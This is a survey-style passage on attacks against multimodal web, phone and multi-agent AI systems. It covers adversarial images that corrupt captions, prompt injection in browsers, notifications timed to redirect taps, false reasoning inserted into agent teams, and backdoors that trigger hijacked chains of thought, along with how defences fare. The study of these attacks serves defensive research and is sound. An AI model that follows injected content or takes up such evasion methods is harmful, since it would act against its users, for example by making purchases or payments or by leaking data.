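To compare these designs, Wu and colleagues needed a measure of how much harm a single output could do. They define the adversarial influence of an output c, written AdvIn(c), as the highest attack success rate to expect from c alone if the attacker interferes with nothing after it. An arrow e then gets a weight, which is the average over the outputs that pass along it:

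λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)]

If the website always responds to an action the same way, AdvIn(c) is 0 or 1. A caption scores 1 if a policy model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal, and an action scores 1 if it leads to that goal. The weight is therefore the share of runs in which a harmful output passes along the arrow.

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest motorcycle on a classifieds site. An attacker selling a more expensive one alters its photo to make the captioner generate a caption describing it as the cheapest. The captioner generates this false caption in 80 of 100 runs, so the arrow from the captioner to the policy model has a weight of 0.8. The policy model selects the attacker's motorcycle in half of those 80 runs, so the arrow carrying its actions has a weight of 0.4. If no later component blocks those actions, the attack success rate is 40%.

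The first weight stays at 0.8 no matter how often this policy model ignores captions, because another policy model might follow every one. Wu and colleagues can therefore measure a captioner once and reuse the result for several agents. Dividing the second weight by the first gives a follow-through rate of 50%, provided the attack reaches the policy model only through the caption. If the altered photo also appears in the screenshot, it may mislead the policy model directly.

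### Two hundred tasks for an attacker

The test bed, VWA-Adv, adds 200 attacks to VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classifieds site, a shopping site and a Reddit-style forum. Wu and colleagues sampled VisualWebArena tasks and kept only those that the best available agent completed without an attack. For each task, they picked an image or piece of text that the agent had come across and wrote a goal for the attacker. Some goals are to change a fact, such as an item's price or colour, and others are to change what the agent does, such as making it add an item to the cart.

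The attacker is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who can change their own listing but not other listings, the site's design, the agent or its user's request. Depending on their access, they add one piece of text or change one image. The image takes up less than 5% of the page's pixels, and each of its pixels changes by at most 16 of 256 brightness levels, which is hard to notice.

A script checks the agent's answer and the final state of the site, such as what is in the cart or which page is open. An attack succeeds only if the agent achieves the attacker's specific goal, so a crash doesn't count. Each run starts on the page that contains the altered image or text, so the success rates don't account for the chance that an agent never visits the attacker's listing. That chance could be large on a real site.

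### A captioner as a way in

The captioner is often an open model, so the attacker can compute a change to the image that makes a chosen caption as probable as possible. The caption can be a false description or an instruction to the agent. Hiding instructions in content that an agent will read is called prompt injection. The captioner turns the altered pixels into text for the policy model, so an attacker who controls only a photo can carry out prompt injection.

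An attacker without access to any component's parameters can alter the photo to match a false description on four open CLIP encoders and hope that the change transfers. This resembles the description term in CAD. The table shows the results in per cent for agents with GPT-4o as the policy model.

| Attack | False captions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Text added to the listing | – | 40 |
| Altered image, open captioner | 92 | 31 |
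| Altered image, GPT-4o writes its own captions | 38 | 19 |
| Altered image, no captions | – | 10 |

Corrupting the open captioner was easy, but only about a third of the false captions led to the attacker's goal. The same attack succeeded 67% of the time on the older GPT-4V.

The attack through the open captioner succeeded three times as often as the attack on an agent without captions. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of attacking an intermediate decision, because the first attacker had the captioner's parameters and the second had no parameters. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because both attacks used the CLIP method. Having GPT-4o write captions before it acted raised the attack's success from 10% to 19%.

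One likely reason is that a captioner receives each photo by itself, while the policy model receives it as a small part of a busy page. In a simplified test, Wu and colleagues placed an altered image 128 pixels wide in a blank screenshot with three ordinary images. The attack worked 29% of the time when the screenshot was 2,048 pixels wide and 45% when it was 512 pixels wide. Adding text that described the original images reduced these rates to 13% and 22%. Captioning a photo separately removes the surrounding text that could contradict the false content. Phone agents may also be more vulnerable, since each image fills more of a small screen.

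A second captioner can also protect the agent. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o caption every image and replace any of the open captioner's captions that disagreed with its own. This reduced the success rate of the attack on the open captioner to nearly zero. An attacker who expected the check could use the CLIP method, which corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's captions, so the check guarantees only that the success rate stays below about 38%. It is also expensive, because 70% of the pages contained more than ten images.

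### Evaluators and search

Wu and colleagues then tested the evaluator and the value function using GPT-4o with the open captioner. They gave each component either a true caption of the photo or the false one. With neither component, the attack succeeded 31% of the time. The table gives the success rates (%) with each component added.

| Added component | False caption to policy model only | False caption to both | False caption to added component only |
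|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 25 | 36 | 8 |
| Value function | 26 | 38 | 8 |

The evaluator's effect depended on the second attempt. With a true caption, the evaluator accepted attacker-controlled runs in 18% of tasks and rejected them in 13%. The agent then achieved the attacker's goal on the second attempt in another 7% of tasks, for a total of 25%. With a false caption, the evaluator accepted such runs in 21% of tasks, and second attempts added 15%. It also rejected some runs that were doing what the user wanted, and in 6% of tasks its notes pushed the policy model towards the attacker's goal.

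Search failed in a different way, through its value function. A value function with a true caption tends to give the attacker's action a low score, so the search picks something else, but with a false caption it may give that action the highest score. This can happen even when the policy model has a true caption, because the search considers several different actions, including some that the policy model would rarely choose alone. Exploring more options makes it more likely that one of them will suit the attacker.

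None of these changes is large. A rise from 31% to 36% is ten more tasks out of 200, and chance could explain part of it. But the evaluator and the value function show the same pattern in both directions, which makes it more believable.

The protected evaluator is also somewhat artificial, since the researchers gave it a true caption by hand. If every component of an agent used the same captioner's output, a false caption would reach the evaluator too, and the 36% figure would apply.

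### What developers report in 2026

These results are out of date, since GPT-4o and the other models in the study are from 2024 or earlier. Wu and colleagues already suspected that GPT-4o did better than GPT-4V because OpenAI had trained it to give untrusted text less authority than the user's instructions. Developers' recent tests mostly measure prompt injection, not false captions.

The most detailed browser figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic tested its models in 129 browser environments, where professional red-teamers (people hired to find weaknesses) put attacks in screenshots or page text. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether each one succeeded. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of environments in which at least one did.

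| Model | Successful attempts | Environments breached | Environments breached with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning | 0.93% | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | 3.70% | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, without reasoning | 4.30% | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5, with reasoning | 29.7% | 71 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 31.5% | 81 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without reasoning | 17.8% | 60 | 1 |

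Auto mode adds one safeguard that inspects incoming content for injected instructions and another that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlighted Opus 5's zero breaches with auto mode, but the model by itself still failed in 11 to 15 of the 129 environments. If those environments were a random sample, zero breaches with auto mode would still be consistent with a true breach rate of up to about 2.3%.

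Reasoning had no consistent effect. It made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable in the browser but less vulnerable in Anthropic's coding test, where 7% of attack attempts succeeded with reasoning and 17% without. For Opus 5, reasoning made little difference in either test.

Attack success rates also depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The technology news site VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In July, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios. The attacker breached Opus 5 in one scenario and Opus 4.8 in seven.

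Newer models have not always done better. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites a drop in the share of browser scenarios breached, from 49.36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6. The later Opus 4.8 failed in 63% of Anthropic's 129 environments. Harder attacks may explain some of the difference, so figures from different system cards aren't directly comparable.

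Comparable browser figures from other developers are scarce. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published injection results for GPT-5.5 only for connectors, which link a model to outside services, and that Google had published none for Gemini 3. The closest comparison across companies uses a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan that covers coding, tool use and computer use. Its injections are designed to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, though it tested its own models without extra safeguards. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol.

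Products can fail in ways that benchmarks miss. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers from the company Zenity demonstrated attacks on five AI browser products using calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, they made Anthropic's browser extension send phishing emails without the user's knowledge. These demonstrations don't contradict a low average attack success rate, because a demonstration requires only one successful attack.

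### Misleading pages without an obvious instruction

Smaller open models fared much worse in independent tests. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed agents ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to prove that the user is human. The button led to an attacker's page or download, but the screenshot did not show its destination. They counted an attack as complete if the agent requested the file, typed something into a false sign-in form or granted a permission before any safeguard intervened. They scored diversion to the attacker's page separately.

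The agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Without defences, the attack succeeded in 92% of runs when the agent saw only screenshots and 89% when it also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attacker who knew how each defence worked and could revise the pop-up in response averaged a 92% success rate against both kinds of agent. The revised pages also worked on two other open models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%.

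These rates don't refute Anthropic's, since the models are much smaller. The set-up may also favour the attacker, because each page was a picture of a website with a pop-up on top, and an agent that ignored the pop-up may have had little else to click. The attack is still interesting because it misleads the agent about what a button is for, without any openly malicious instruction. Clicking then seems a reasonable way to continue the user's task. When Zhang and colleagues tried pop-ups that stated the malicious task openly, several defences reduced the success rate to almost zero.

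One of the defences, DeAction, resembles Wu and colleagues' evaluator but checks each action before the agent carries it out. Against the screenshot-only agent, DeAction reduced the attack's success rate from 92% to 61% when the attacker did not account for it, but the rate rose to 88% when the attacker adapted. For the agent with the extra list, the rate fell from 89% to 70% and rose only to 74% after adaptation. DeAction used the same Qwen model as the agent, so the two may share some weaknesses.

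Zhang and colleagues excluded computed changes to individual pixels, and Anthropic defines prompt injection as a hidden malicious instruction, so neither measured the effect of altering a photo only to make a product look different or cheaper. Zhao, Li and colleagues showed with M-Attack-V2 that current models can still misdescribe altered photos, but they didn't test whether a browser agent would then buy the wrong item.

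Newer image attacks target the agent's choice of what to click. *MIRAGE* (2026) counts an attack at this stage as successful only if the agent names both the intended action and the exact page element, such as clicking the purchase button. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) follows the attack through to the browser command. An agent's software may list the page elements before the model chooses one, then convert the choice into a command. The attacker therefore computes the image change over many versions of the page, with different surrounding items and positions, so that the agent still selects the attacker's content when the layout changes.

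## Phone agents misled by notifications

The attacks on web agents put false content on a page before the agent took its screenshot. On a phone, an attacker can also change the screen after the screenshot, while the agent is still deciding what to do. *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks* tested both kinds of attack on Android. Its attack, AEIA-MN (active environmental injection attack via mobile notifications), uses a text message, which Android displays on top of whatever app is open.

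The attack uses text messages because a notification from an app would require the user to install the app first. A collapsed notification has room for only about 40 characters, but it covers 13.4% of a phone's screen on average, compared with 1.2% on a laptop, and it often hides a search bar or several buttons.

### Before the reasoning or during it

A phone agent works in a loop. It takes a screenshot, a list of the buttons and fields on the screen, or both. A model reasons from this input, the user's goal and a memory of earlier steps, then chooses an action. The agent's software carries out the action, such as a tap, and the loop repeats until the model decides that the task is finished. If s_k is the screen at step k, g the goal, m the memory, R the reasoning and E the phone's response to an action, then:

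a_k = R(g, s_k, m)

s_{k+1} = E(s_k, a_k)

AEIA-MN can interfere with either line. In what can be called the text attack, the notification is on the screen before the agent observes it, so the model reasons from an altered screen s′_k:

a′_k = R(g, s′_k, m)

In the main tests, the message claimed that the agent's task was already complete. A model that accepts this claim ends the task early.

In the timing attack, the notification arrives after the screenshot. The model reasons from the original screen and may choose the right action, but the software applies that action to the altered screen:

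s_{k+1} = E(s′_k, a_k)

If the notification covers the button that the agent is about to tap, the tap opens the message instead.

The paper's example shows both attacks on M3A, an agent that receives screenshots and a list of screen elements. The agent used GPT-4o in this example. At the third step, the text attack added its notification to the screen. The model's reasoning then differed from its reasoning in the unattacked run, and the agent ended the task too soon.

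The timing attack came at the sixth step, presumably in a separate run, when the agent needed to tap a save button. A notification appeared while the model was reasoning. The reasoning didn't change, but the tap meant for the save button opened the messaging app.

### Results on older models

The researchers used 61 easy tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone tasks, and 45 popular-app tasks from a benchmark for another agent, AppAgent. The table gives M3A's results on AndroidWorld in per cent. "Completed" is the share of tasks the benchmark counted as done, and "success" is the paper's attack success rate.

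| Model | No attack: completed | Text: completed | Text: success | Timing: completed | Timing: success | Both: completed | Both: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 39 | 59 | 34 | 25 | 20 | 72 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 38 | 19 | 18 | 18 | 26 | 15 | 38 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 13 | 12 | 81 | 12 | 16 | 11 | 93 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 2 | 21 | 3 | 23 | 2 | 21 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 2 | 2 | 24 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 31 |

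The paper's abstract reports a maximum attack success rate of 93%, for GLM-4V-Plus with both attacks. This is a poor measure of the harm done, because the model completed only 13% of tasks without an attack and still completed 11% with both. The 11% includes tasks that the benchmark counts as complete even if the agent does nothing, such as turning on Wi-Fi that is already on. Removing them leaves 2%, but the paper gives no corrected figure for the runs without an attack.

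The definition of success also inflates the rates. The text attack succeeds if the agent takes fewer steps than it did without the attack, and the timing attack succeeds if the agent taps the notification. When the two attacks are combined, either result counts. The number of steps may vary between runs of the same task, so some runs would be shorter by chance. The text attack's 21% success rate on Qwen2-VL-7B could be mostly chance. Its effect on GLM-4V-Plus is harder to attribute to chance, since the average M3A run became 7.3 steps shorter.

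GPT-4o shows the harm more clearly because it could do most of the tasks. Its completion rate fell from 61% to 39% with the text attack, 34% with the timing attack and 20% with both. These figures look more like two separate harms than the amplified damage the researchers designed the combination to cause. If each attack independently removed a share of the completed tasks, the completion rate would be about 22%, close to the 20% observed. For I3A, an agent that receives only screenshots, the same calculation gives 20%, but GPT-4o completed 29% of the tasks under both attacks.

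GPT-4o tapped the notification in 25% of tasks on M3A and 26% on I3A and T3A. The text attack's success rate varied much more, from 59% on M3A and I3A to 29% on T3A, which receives only the list of screen elements. The form of the input therefore seems to affect whether a message misleads the model, but not whether a badly timed notification intercepts its tap.

However, the tests don't fully separate the two attacks. The timing attack used the same misleading message, so a notification that failed to intercept a tap could still mislead the model at the next step. A harmless message would have isolated the effect of timing. With GLM-4V-Plus on T3A, the timing attack raised the completion rate from 3% to 16%. The attack left the phone showing the message, the agent ended tasks early, and the benchmark wrongly counted many of them as complete.

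The text attack can also hide buttons. On AppAgent, it had a 0% success rate against GLM-4V-Plus, but the completion rate still fell from 20% to 11%, perhaps because the notification covered something the agent needed. The highest attack success rate on AppAgent was 84%, for Qwen2-VL-7B with both attacks, and the model's completion rate fell from 29% to 20%. The timing attack was weaker there and succeeded in 9% to 11% of tasks.

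The researchers tested only one defence, a prompt telling the agent to ignore notification content unrelated to its goal, which they tried against the text attack. GPT-4o's completion rate on M3A rose from 39% to 40%, still far below its normal 61%, and it fell slightly on I3A and T3A. Across all the models and agents, attack success rose more often than it fell. The researchers also suggest turning notifications off, though some tasks may depend on them. Another suggestion is to have the model check its own reasoning. This might help against the text attack, but the extra reasoning would also leave more time for the timing attack.

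### Correct reasoning with the wrong effect

A prompt about notifications can't stop the timing attack, because the input contains no notification when the model reasons. The attack changes what the chosen action does, without affecting the model's reasoning or its choice of action. It therefore falls outside the product p(r | x + δ, q) × p(a | r, x + δ, q), which covers only those two steps. The follow-through rate doesn't apply either, because no intermediate decision is corrupted.

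The agent identifies the right goal and the right button, and its chosen action matches its reasoning, so neither reading the reasoning nor comparing it with the action would reveal the error. Detecting the error requires comparing the screenshot with the screen at the moment of the tap. The next screenshot may show that the agent is in the wrong app, but by then the tap may have sent a message or made a payment.

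The experiment made the timing easier than it would be for a real attacker. The models took about 3 to 12 seconds to reason on average, and a notification took about 1.2 seconds to appear. The researchers launched the attack just as the reasoning began. Someone sending a text message from elsewhere can't see when a model starts reasoning, though a message sent at a random time might still arrive before it finishes. The attacker also can't choose where the notification appears, which probably explains why GPT-4o tapped it in only about a quarter of tasks.

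### Newer phone agents and malicious apps

An attacker with an app on the phone has more control over timing and position. In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this on six open-source Android agents, most of them using the newer model Qwen3-VL-Plus. Their malicious app needed no sensitive permissions. It showed the agent an ordinary button, then, while the model was reasoning, brought to the front another app with a sensitive button in the same position. The agent's tap pressed the sensitive button instead.

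The average delay between screenshot and tap ranged from 4.2 to 15.4 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. Redirecting a single tap worked every time on all six agents, and the redirected tap could send a text message or install an app. Some of the agents choose an element from a list but then tap the coordinates of its centre, so the tap lands on whatever is there by then. This may also be why choosing from a list did not protect T3A from badly timed notifications.

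Agents often notice that they are in the wrong app and go back to the original one. Qian and colleagues used this recovery behavior to set up further taps. Restricting an agent to certain apps made it return more directly, which also helped the attacker.

An attacker could redirect a single tap just by changing the screen at the right moment, but a confirmation dialog made the agent look at the screen again, so the attacker also had to mislead the agent about whether to confirm. When a redirected tap led to a dialog about deleting files, the agents refused to confirm in 59 of 60 trials. When the malicious app had first shown them a plausible reason to delete files, they confirmed in 34 of 60.

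### Checking the screen again before acting

The natural defence is to check the screen again just before the tap. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on web pages in *Atomicity for Agents*. They first ran ten open-source browser agents on 14 cases where the page changed during reasoning, and all ten failed on some. Three agents that identify page elements through the page's code, rather than by position, resisted pop-ups and shifting layouts but still failed when the content changed and the layout didn't. In one case, a ticket's price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had decided to buy it for at most $600.

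Jiang and colleagues' defence records changes to the page while the model reasons. Just before the agent acts, the defence checks for relevant changes, and if it finds one, it cancels the action and alerts the user. On the one agent they tested, this cut the share of cases with a harmful result from 100% to 0%, although the agent did not necessarily finish its task. A warning in the prompt made no difference. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the action, but an attacker would find it hard to predict. On a page with constantly changing adverts, the defence could interrupt the agent often.

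*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reports a similar test of Claude Opus 4.6 on a Linux desktop where the attacker was already running a program. The delay between screenshot and action averaged 6.5 seconds over ten tasks. A banner in the corner of the screen, the closest equivalent to a phone notification, redirected none of 45 clicks. It covered less than 2% of the screen and was far from the buttons the agent was trying to click. A full-screen window redirected 30 of 45 clicks, and a smaller window placed exactly over the target redirected all 45. Much of the danger of phone notifications may therefore come from the phone's small screen.

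Xu's defence takes a new screenshot before each click and compares it with the old one, around the target and across the whole screen. It also looks for new windows with suspicious titles. These checks take less than a tenth of a second and stopped every attack that used a visible window. They failed in 44 of 45 trials when the attacker placed an invisible layer over a web page, because the two screenshots looked the same.

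The defence also cancelled all 45 actions in the corner-banner trials, even though the banner had never redirected a click. A phone agent with such a strict rule would stop whenever a notification arrived, so anyone who could send it messages could stall it. Xu reports no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but those trials used a quiet desktop, where false alarms are less likely.

Once a check finds a change, the agent still has to decide what to do. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compared three responses without an attacker, using the model Qwen3.8-27B on tasks such as clicking a moving balloon. The agent kept its original click, ran the model again, or updated only the click's position from a newer screenshot. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels a second, the original click hit it in all 100 trials. Running the model again produced a click that missed every time,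 because the balloon had moved further by the time the click arrived. At 4 pixels a second, both methods missed in every trial, while the updated click always hit.

Running the model again worked in 99% of trials when the balloon jumped once and then stayed still. An ordinary notification is also a single change, so an agent could probably recover from one the same way. But an attacker could send another message during each new round of reasoning.

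Updating the click takes about a thousandth of a second, which leaves much less time for another change. But Chen and Wang wrote their updates for particular tasks, and an update helps only if the intended action is still right. When a trading signal reversed while the agent was reasoning, the agent needed to make a new decision, and moving its click was not enough. An attacker might also exploit the update by showing a convincing copy of the button the software searches for.

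## Corrupted reasoning passed between agents

In a team of agents, one agent's mistake can become the starting point for another's work. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, attacked teams of multimodal agents in ten ways. Their framework, HAM3, sorts the attacks into three layers: what the agents perceive, what they tell one another and how they reason. They conclude that reasoning is the weakest layer, where attacks succeeded up to 78.3% of the time.

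The teams answered questions about photographs from GQA, a dataset that often requires several steps of reasoning. A master agent planned the work for six specialists, which handled jobs such as describing the image and detecting objects. If x is a specialist's input, HAM3 writes its output as:

o = f₃(f₂(f₁(x)))

Here f₁ is perception, f₂ communication and f₃ reasoning. The master combines the specialists' outputs with a function Φ:

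o_master = f₃(f₂(Φ(o₁, …, o₆)))

The master's formula has no f₁. Read literally, this means the master never looks at the photograph, so it can catch a specialist's mistake only if another specialist's report contradicts it.

### One example from each layer

In Zhou and colleagues' example of a perception attack, a photograph shows a woman riding an elephant, and the user asks what the animal is. The attacker edits the photograph and rewrites the question to ask what colour the woman's horse is. The team of agents answers that the horse is brown. If the edited photograph shows a brown horse, the team has correctly answered the question it received, but the attack still counts as a success.

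A communication attack can make agents wait for each other. The attacker changes two agents' instructions so that the first always asks the second for verification and the second always asks the first to repeat the analysis. The team never finishes, even if both agents interpret the photograph correctly.

The main reasoning attack changes an agent's chain of thought. If the original chain is CoT = [r₁, …, r_T], the attacked chain is:

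CoT′ = G(CoT, r*, τ)

The operation G inserts a false step r* at the positions τ or replaces the steps already there with it. The false step may be that a tool is broken, that answering would be unsafe, or that the task contains a contradiction. On the elephant question, the object-detection agent might wrongly conclude that its detector has failed. It would then tell the master that it can't identify the animal, and the master might pass this on as the team's answer.

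The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters but must be able to write into the agents' working text. This would normally require control of part of the software that runs the agents. An outsider who can only supply a photograph can't do it directly.

When agents share or summarise their chains of reasoning, a false step can reach agents that the attacker never touched. Zhou and colleagues argue that one corrupted segment can mislead whole sub-teams this way. However, their procedure adds false reasoning to every agent on a target list, and they don't say how many agents were on it, so the experiment doesn't isolate how an error spreads from one agent to the rest.

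### Results for three team designs

The agents in each team all followed one of three designs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes ReAct as a loop in which an agent writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result. Plan-and-Solve agents write a plan first and then carry it out. Reflexion agents review an attempt and try again, as the reflexion web agent did.

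Zhou and colleagues drew tasks from a pool of 5,984 image–question pairs and tested five models from 2025 or earlier: two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, GLM-4V-Plus, o1-mini and GPT-4o. The attack success rate is the share of tasks that the team of agents solved without an attack but failed when attacked. The table gives the average rate across the five models, in per cent.

| Layer | What the attacker changes | ReAct | Plan-and-Solve | Reflexion |
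|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Image | 50 | 37 | 41 |
| Perception | Question | 47 | 44 | 41 |
| Perception | Image and question | 51 | 48 | 43 |
| Communication | Team members (fake agents) | 50 | 43 | 43 |
| Communication | Delegation (circular waiting) | 57 | 53 | 46 |
| Communication | Shared memory | 47 | 51 | 43 |
| Communication | Instructions to several agents | 54 | 47 | 42 |
| Reasoning | Tools (fake tools) | 71 | 58 | 53 |
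| Reasoning | An agent's role | 52 | 49 | 46 |
| Reasoning | Chain of thought | 72 | 59 | 54 |

Changing the chain of thought had the highest average success rate in every design, with fake tools close behind. The paper's claim that reasoning attacks were the most successful "across all settings" is too strong, because with Plan-and-Solve and the two Qwen models, circular waiting succeeded 72% and 67% of the time, more than any reasoning attack. A smaller test on 60 chart questions with GPT-4o gave a similar ranking, but with ReAct the chain-of-thought attack succeeded on only four more questions than the image attack.

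For all ten attacks and all three designs, the larger Qwen model's rate is 5.1 or 5.2 percentage points below the smaller one's. This is hard to explain, because separate experiments would normally produce much more varied differences, and the paper doesn't comment on it. Leaving out the larger model changes the averages in the table by at most 3.4 points, so the ranking doesn't depend on that model, but its results shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

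### A better target or better access

Averaged over all the models and designs, attacks that changed the chain of thought succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 43% for attacks that changed the image. An image attack has to mislead the agent before the mistake can ruin the answer. An attack on the chain skips the first step because the attacker inserts the false reasoning directly in every trial. The 62% is therefore close to the rate at which false reasoning ruins the answer once it is present, while the 43% is also lowered by image attacks that never misled the agent.

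HAM3 doesn't report how often the altered images misled an agent. If they did so in 70% of trials, an illustrative figure, and 62% of those mistakes ruined the answer, the image attack would succeed about 43% of the time, which matches the observed rate. A false perception would then be as damaging as a false step of reasoning, and the gap between the two attacks' success rates would come entirely from differences in access.

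The other attacks suggest that being able to write inside the system isn't enough on its own for a high success rate. An attacker who changes the shared memory, the instructions or an agent's role also writes inside the system, but these attacks averaged only 47% to 49%, about the same as changing the image and the question together (48%).

The content of the false text may matter more than where it appears in the chain. Some of the inserted steps claim that a tool is broken, which could have a similar effect to giving the agent a fake tool. The average rates for the two attacks differ by only about one point in each design. Part of the success may therefore come from depriving agents of their tools or making them refuse, without giving them a false belief about the photograph. That would be disruption, like the stop-reasoning attack on single models, and would provide only weak evidence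 about the effect of planted premises such as "the light is green".

A fairer comparison would put the same content in different places. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested text-based agents by placing an identical malicious instruction in either a tool's output or its description. Moving the instruction from the output to the description raised attack success on Gemini-3-Flash from 9% to 75% but lowered it on GPT-4.1 from 55% to 7%. Across 13 models, which model was more robust depended on the location in 35 of the 78 possible pairs. Location can therefore matter even when the content is fixed, but no single location was worst for every model.

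HAM3's image attacks are also fairly simple. They edit the scene or add misleading text to it, rather than computing a perturbation as M-Attack-V2 does. A stronger image attack might narrow the gap. HAM3 doesn't include an attack on the output itself. Someone who can write into the master's chain of thought might be able to replace its final answer too, which would presumably succeed almost every time. The study therefore can't show that corrupting a step works better than attacking the output with the same access.

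### Early and late steps

Zhou and colleagues suggest that false early steps do more damage because later reasoning amplifies them. Their notation includes the position τ, but they don't report results by position. Results from work on single text models are mixed.

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that an error in the first step can carry through and substantially degrade the final prediction. The researchers created that step by taking a complete solution and changing the number it reached, so the model started with a wrong result as well as flawed reasoning.

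In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found that the damage depends on where the chain states its answer. Corrupting the last third of worked arithmetic solutions lowered a small model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed the sentence stating the answer, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. In a separate set of problems whose last steps didn't restate the answer, corrupting the first third lowered it by 77 points. Models of three to seven billion parameters often followed a wrong stated answer even when the reasoning before it was correct, but a 32-billion-parameter model almost never did.

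When one agent in a team summarizes its work for another, it tends to keep its conclusion and drop the steps behind it, so the receiving agent may get a wrong answer with nothing to check it against. An early false step would then spread only if it had already changed the conclusion.

### Whether other agents correct the error

None of the three designs contained the attacks. Without an attack, the teams completed 59% to 61% of tasks. Reasoning attacks reduced this to 24% with ReAct, 28% with Plan-and-Solve and 31% with Reflexion. Reflexion held up best on average, but with GPT-4o the chain-of-thought attack succeeded more often against Reflexion (52%) than against Plan-and-Solve (49%). The chain-of-thought attack's lowest success rate for any model and design was 45%.

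Zhou and colleagues believe that teams often correct perception and communication errors by comparing the agents' outputs. Their experiments don't test this, because they don't compare these teams with a single agent or with a team whose agents can't communicate. When an attack failed, another agent may have corrected the error, or the attacked agent may have ignored the false content.

They also sorted the failures by how many agents were wrong. Several agents gave the same or compatible wrong outputs in 58% of failures from reasoning attacks, 59% from perception attacks and 50% from communication attacks. The reasoning figure is no higher than the perception figure, so these results don't suggest that false reasoning spreads unusually well between agents. As with CAD, the matching errors may also have a common cause, such as the same altered photograph or the same kind of inserted text.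 *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents with the same underlying model can make correlated errors. In most of the remaining failures, only one agent was wrong, but the others' work didn't correct the final answer.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured the spread itself in teams that exchange text. They planted one false claim in the first agent's instructions and tracked which agents adopted it. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t, their model is:

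s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βs_j(t))]

The product runs over every agent j whose messages reach agent i. β is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to another in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. In the team structures tested, the fitted value of β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 and δ never exceeded 0.025, so agents adopted the claim readily and almost never dropped it. The claim reached every agent in five of six software frameworks, including some with reviewers. But it was a plausible, outdated notice about a data source, so the agents may have had little reason to doubt it.

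In two frameworks where a supervisor coordinates workers, a false claim planted in the supervisor reached the whole team, while one planted in a worker had an infection rate of only 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. HAM3's teams are organized similarly, so corrupting the master may be much more damaging than corrupting a specialist, but the HAM3 paper doesn't report results for individual agents.

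A supervisor helps most when it can compare several attempts at the same job. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in a text-based team faulty. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in teams of equals and 23.7% in teams that passed work down a line, though injected errors improved the results of some debating teams. They credit the hierarchical teams' resilience to a higher-level agent that received different versions of an answer. HAM3's master oversees specialists with different jobs, so it may have no second version to compare with a false report.

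Later agents could check earlier agents' descriptions against the photograph, but they may give it little attention. In *Visual Multi-Agent System*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes that arise in teams of multimodal agents without an attacker. In one model, the average share of attention given to the image fell from 16.5% in the first agent's turn to 6.3% in the twentieth, while attention to instructions, including earlier agents' descriptions, rose. They link this shift to visual mistakes that grow as agents pass them on in words.

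In *Agent Smith*, by contrast, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated a deliberate attack on up to one million LLaVA-1.5 agents chatting in random pairs. One adversarial image in a single agent's memory was enough to make almost all of them behave harmfully, with no further action by the attacker. The attack was meant to cause harmful behaviour rather than wrong answers, but the result shows that an attack can start with perception and still spread through a population of agents.

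## Hidden triggers that make a model argue for a wrong answer

The attacker in HAM3 had to insert false reasoning into the agents' working text while they ran. An attacker who controls a model's training can instead plant a backdoor that makes the model write false reasoning itself whenever a trigger, such as a small logo, appears in the image. In *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four such backdoors and a detector called InertiaGuard.

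### Changing the model instead of the image

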